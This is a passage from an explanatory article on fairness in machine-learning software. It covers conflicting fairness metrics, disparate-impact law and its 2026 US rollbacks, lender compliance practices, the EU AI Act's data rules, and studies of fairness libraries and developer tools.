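The argument works for EOD and AOD, which compare decisions with labels, but not for SPD, which ignores the labels. Xiao and colleagues still count lower SPD among their successes. A team also has to decide which kind of performance matters. The employer's 81.6% accurate model finds fewer of the qualified women than of the qualified men, but it makes fewer mistakes about women overall. And "performs worse for women" only means that the model's decisions about women match the managers' past decisions less often.

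### Requirements that cannot all hold

A model that reproduced all the employer's labels would have an EOD of 0 but an SPD of 0.20. A tester would report a bug if checking for equal hiring rates, but not if checking for equal true positive rates. Equalizing the hiring rates would require at least 80 decisions that contradict the labels.

Another conflict arises when a model makes mistakes. The employer might want equal error rates, so that qualified men and women are equally likely to be offered a job, and so are unqualified men and women. It might also want equal precision, so that the men and women who get offers are equally likely to be qualified. The table shows one model for each requirement.

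| Model | Group | Qualified people hired | Unqualified people hired | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Men | 192 of 240 (80%) | 72 of 360 (20%) | 73% |
| | Women | 64 of 80 (80%) | 64 of 320 (20%) | 50% |
| Equal precision | Men | 192 of 240 (80%) | 48 of 360 (13%) | 80% |
| | Women | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 320 (5%) | 80% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why no adjustment can fix this. Let b be the share of a group that is qualified, v the precision, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Then

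f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

The first fraction is 0.67 for men and 0.25 for women. If both sexes have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the men's false positive rate must be 2.67 times the women's, as it is in the table. A useful model can equalise all three only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if it never hires anyone unqualified.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. For both men and women, a score of 60% should mean a 60% chance of being qualified. Qualified men and women should have the same average score, and so should unqualified men and women. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the same share of men and women are qualified. They can approximately hold only if one of those two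 situations approximately holds.

A public dispute over Compas, the software behind the dataset of that name, illustrates the conflict. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

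Unfairness may still be a defect despite these proofs, since ordinary software requirements can contradict each other too. But an engineer can only point out the contradiction. FairRF, for example, can produce several models to choose from, but somebody first has to decide which measures it compares.

### Two views of what the records mean

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, traced the choice to two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the records describe people's abilities accurately. Under "we're all equal", which MAAT's undersampling also assumes, the groups do not differ in the abilities that matter, so a gap in the records comes from how people made the records.

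If the employer hired 80 more women to equalise the rates, it would add 80 mistakes under the first assumption and could correct 80 under the second. To test which assumption is right, it could ask new reviewers to grade a sample of old applications with names and sex removed. Their grades would be better evidence than any score computed from the labels, although the reviewers might share the managers' assumptions.

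Some firms make this choice without calling it a choice. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed a lawyer whose institution compares a model's predictions for Black and white borrowers with each group's past default rates. The institution considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the historical gap. This test applies the "what you see is what you get" view to loans, and it does not account for the possibility that some borrowers defaulted because earlier lenders had charged them more.

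A real difference between groups can also result from unfair treatment. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university science course whose applicants come from two groups, one of which had better science teaching at school. Equal error rates would give qualified applicants from both groups the same chance of a place. Equal admission rates would compensate for some of the difference in schooling, but whether the university should do that is not a software question.

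### When the fault is outside the code

Critics of the defect view argue that it defines the system too narrowly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "framing trap", in which engineers test a model but leave out the people and institutions around it. The employer's tests start with an application and end with the model's decision, so they miss a job advertisement that reaches mostly men and a manager who overrules the model whenever it recommends a woman. The paper also describes a "solutionism trap", in which engineers never consider that the best answer may not involve technology.

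Suppose the employer requires five years of unbroken experience for a job that doesn't need it. The rule disadvantages women who took parental leave, but a program that applies it to everyone passes every flip test. Dropping the rule would be better than reweighting the data or pruning the network.

Broussard (2023) objects more broadly in *More than a Glitch* that calling bias a glitch suggests a temporary fault in an otherwise sound system, when the bias may come from the society that built the system. A program can then work as intended and still discriminate. Technical language can also make a decision look more neutral than it is. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports concern that developers' biases can pass as objective and reinforce discrimination.

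Software engineers can answer that a requirement is part of the software too, and that a bad requirement is a bug. A review of the requirements could remove the five-year rule or conclude that the firm should not automate the decision at all. This answer is convincing only if someone does this work, and the survey by Soremekun and colleagues found little research on it.

Who takes part in assessing fairness also matters. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, designed a fairness assessment tool, FairAware, with human-resources experts and tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but the researchers still recommend checking that people understand the results before they make higher-stakes decisions. Finding the group with the worst results is easier than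 choosing between equal error rates and equal precision. Job seekers who can do both may still have no say over an employer's requirements.

### US law on disparate impact and different treatment

US employment law prohibits two kinds of discrimination, and fixing one can create the other. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification.

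The usual first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies have generally treated this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's model with 81.6% accuracy fails this check because it selects 20% of women and 44% of men, a ratio of 0.45. The model that reproduces every label also fails, with a ratio of 0.5.

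An employer with a low ratio can still win a case. In the Courthouse News report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) describes the traditional test. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A settings search such as Parfait-ML's could supply that alternative by finding an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

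Many other repairs risk breaking the rule against different treatment. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, sex, religion or national origin. Repairs that set separate cut-offs for men and women would break this rule if applied to an employment test. Reject option classification and the one-sided version of MirrorFair also treat the sexes differently at the point of decision, and LTDD subtracts different amounts from men's and women's experience. A settings search carries less risk, because the engineer can use sex only to measure the gap and leave it out of the model.

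In 2026, the federal government retreated from disparate impact. On June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Knappenberger reports that the office would presume common selection procedures are job-related and would require plaintiffs to propose an equally effective alternative. A repair that Fairea classifies as "win-win" could meet that standard, but a "good" one that lowers accuracy by a point might not.

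Several agencies have acted on similar reasoning:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence.
- The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
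- The Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rule on lending. Black and colleagues point out that this does not change the lending statute, which courts have consistently read as covering disparate impact.

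The National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected to take final action in November to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers can face disparate impact claims even without the guidelines. Congress wrote disparate impact liability into the Civil Rights Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel cannot repeal a statute or bind the courts. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the central legal question about a screening tool is still whether it measures what the job requires. An employer therefore has less reason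 to fear a federal investigation over a gap between groups, but it can still be sued over the gap or over a repair that treats men and women differently.

### How lenders look for less discriminatory models

US lenders have worked under both prohibitions for about 50 years. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what lenders do. Everyone at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a compliance team. Participants said they did this compliance work mainly because regulators examine lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints, so an employer may never face an equivalent check.

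When a model shows a disparity, many lenders search for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most participants described removing one feature at a time and retraining, which works poorly when several features act as proxies. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best, which is close to what Parfait-ML does.

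Lenders seldom use the repairs researchers have developed, because many believe that using protected attributes anywhere in model development could count as disparate treatment. This reading of the law would rule out reweighing, Fair-SMOTE and Correlation Tuning. Black and colleagues do not decide whether it is correct.

As a precaution, lenders often separate the people who build a model from the people who test it for bias. At some firms the builders cannot see the test results, so they learn that they must change the model but not what to change. One institution lets builders run an automated estimate of bias but limits how often they can do so. Its lawyer feared that someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data from the results.

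A lender might not use a fairer model even when one is available. Business executives make the final decision, and some modelling teams refuse any loss of performance. One participant described modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in a performance score was meaningful. Another asked why firms let a model's performance drift down by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but will not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

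### What the EU AI Act requires of data

The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring and for scoring people's credit as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to check training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article sets no threshold such as the four-fifths rule and does not specify whether to use SPD or EOD, so providers have to write their own fairness requirement.

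The Act also addresses a problem that US lenders try to avoid by keeping data apart. In exceptional cases, providers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be insufficient for the task, and providers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The law does not class sex or age as sensitive data, so an employer does not need this exception to compare men with women.

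Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

### Who uses fairness libraries

Das and colleagues searched GitHub for public projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360 and Fairlearn. They found 1,885 candidates, of which 204 actually used one of the libraries. About 71% of these 204 were tutorials, experiments or other learning exercises. The other 60 addressed practical tasks, such as approving credit or predicting which HIV patients would stay in care.

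The 29% share does not show how common these libraries are in industry. Companies keep most of their code private, and Das and colleagues also excluded practical projects with only one contributor, which lowers the share. The study does show how developers use the libraries in public code. They measured group fairness more often than individual fairness. For repairs, they most often used constraints during training, which the lenders would have considered legally risky.

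Das and colleagues also examined 4,212 posts in the libraries' discussion pages. Developers were often unsure what fairness meant for their project and asked others which method to use. Such work can easily go wrong. One code sample in the study measures how far the ratio of the groups' favourable rates is from 0.5, although equal rates give a ratio of 1. If the developer treated a distance of zero as ideal, the best model would give one group half the other's chance of a favourable outcome.

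In *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) asked 155 practitioners to rate 28 fairness practices, such as balancing data. The practitioners considered all 28 relevant and rated those used early in development as the most effective. They also rated the effort as average to high and said they used the practices only moderately often. These ratings are opinions, and the effects of such practices varied widely in the experiments by Parziale and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this survey.

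Interview studies describe similar pressures. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on 26 interviews across 23 countries to examine how teams balance fairness against delivering features and meeting deadlines. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 experts about business constraints that fairness research tends to overlook.

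### Fairness tools for developers

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) is meant to reduce the effort by combining Parfait-ML's search for settings and flip tests in the style of Themis in one tool. A developer uploads a dataset, picks a model from a chart of accuracy and fairness, and clicks on individual people to see whether changing their sex changes the decision. The developer can then edit other features in the altered record.

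Yu and colleagues used this feature to check how often flipping only the protected attribute gives the wrong answer. They took 100 test cases from the Adult dataset and adjusted the related features by hand. Flipping the attribute alone had missed 27.5% of the unfair cases and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the fair ones. One false alarm concerned a Black cleaner who worked 80 hours a week. Changing only his sex removed the high-income prediction, but also changing "husband" to "wife" restored it.

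The adjustments require judgement. In a class exercise, 17 students tried to build a realistic female copy of a man that would get a different prediction from his, and nine succeeded. Fellow students considered all the copies they reviewed realistic, but half of their reviews said the copy differed too much from the original man. Some students thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife, and others thought changing a person's country made the copy too different. So even with a good tool, people may disagree about which applicants are similar enough to deserve the same decision.

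*FairLint-DL*, a code-editor tool that Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari presented in 2026, trains a small neural network on the chosen dataset and checks how changing people's protected attributes affects its output. It then looks for the neurons and features responsible for the differences. The analysis takes about 12 seconds, plus 77 seconds to train the network the first time. The tool reports that 96% of the people tested in the Adult dataset, and all of those in the German dataset, face individual discrimination.

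These figures probably reflect the network's uncertainty more than discrimination. According to the published formula, the tool averages a person's predicted probability over all values of the protected attributes, then calculates the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 bit. Suppose a model gives a woman and an otherwise identical man the same 44% chance of a job. Her sex has made no difference, but the entropy is 0.99 bits. The tool counts any entropy above 0.1 bits as discriminatory, which includes everyone whose average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

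The German results fit this explanation. The network was only 68.5% accurate on a dataset where 70% of people have good credit, so it was probably unsure about almost everyone. The tool also compares the probabilities each person gets under different protected values, dividing the lowest by the highest. That ratio averaged 0.94, which suggests that changing age and sex made little difference. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari present the two results as a conflict between individual and group fairness, but the formula for the ratio also compares versions of the same person.

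The tool also tests its own network rather than the developer's model, which may use different features or settings. It can prompt a developer to look at a dataset more closely, but the developer still has to test the finished model.
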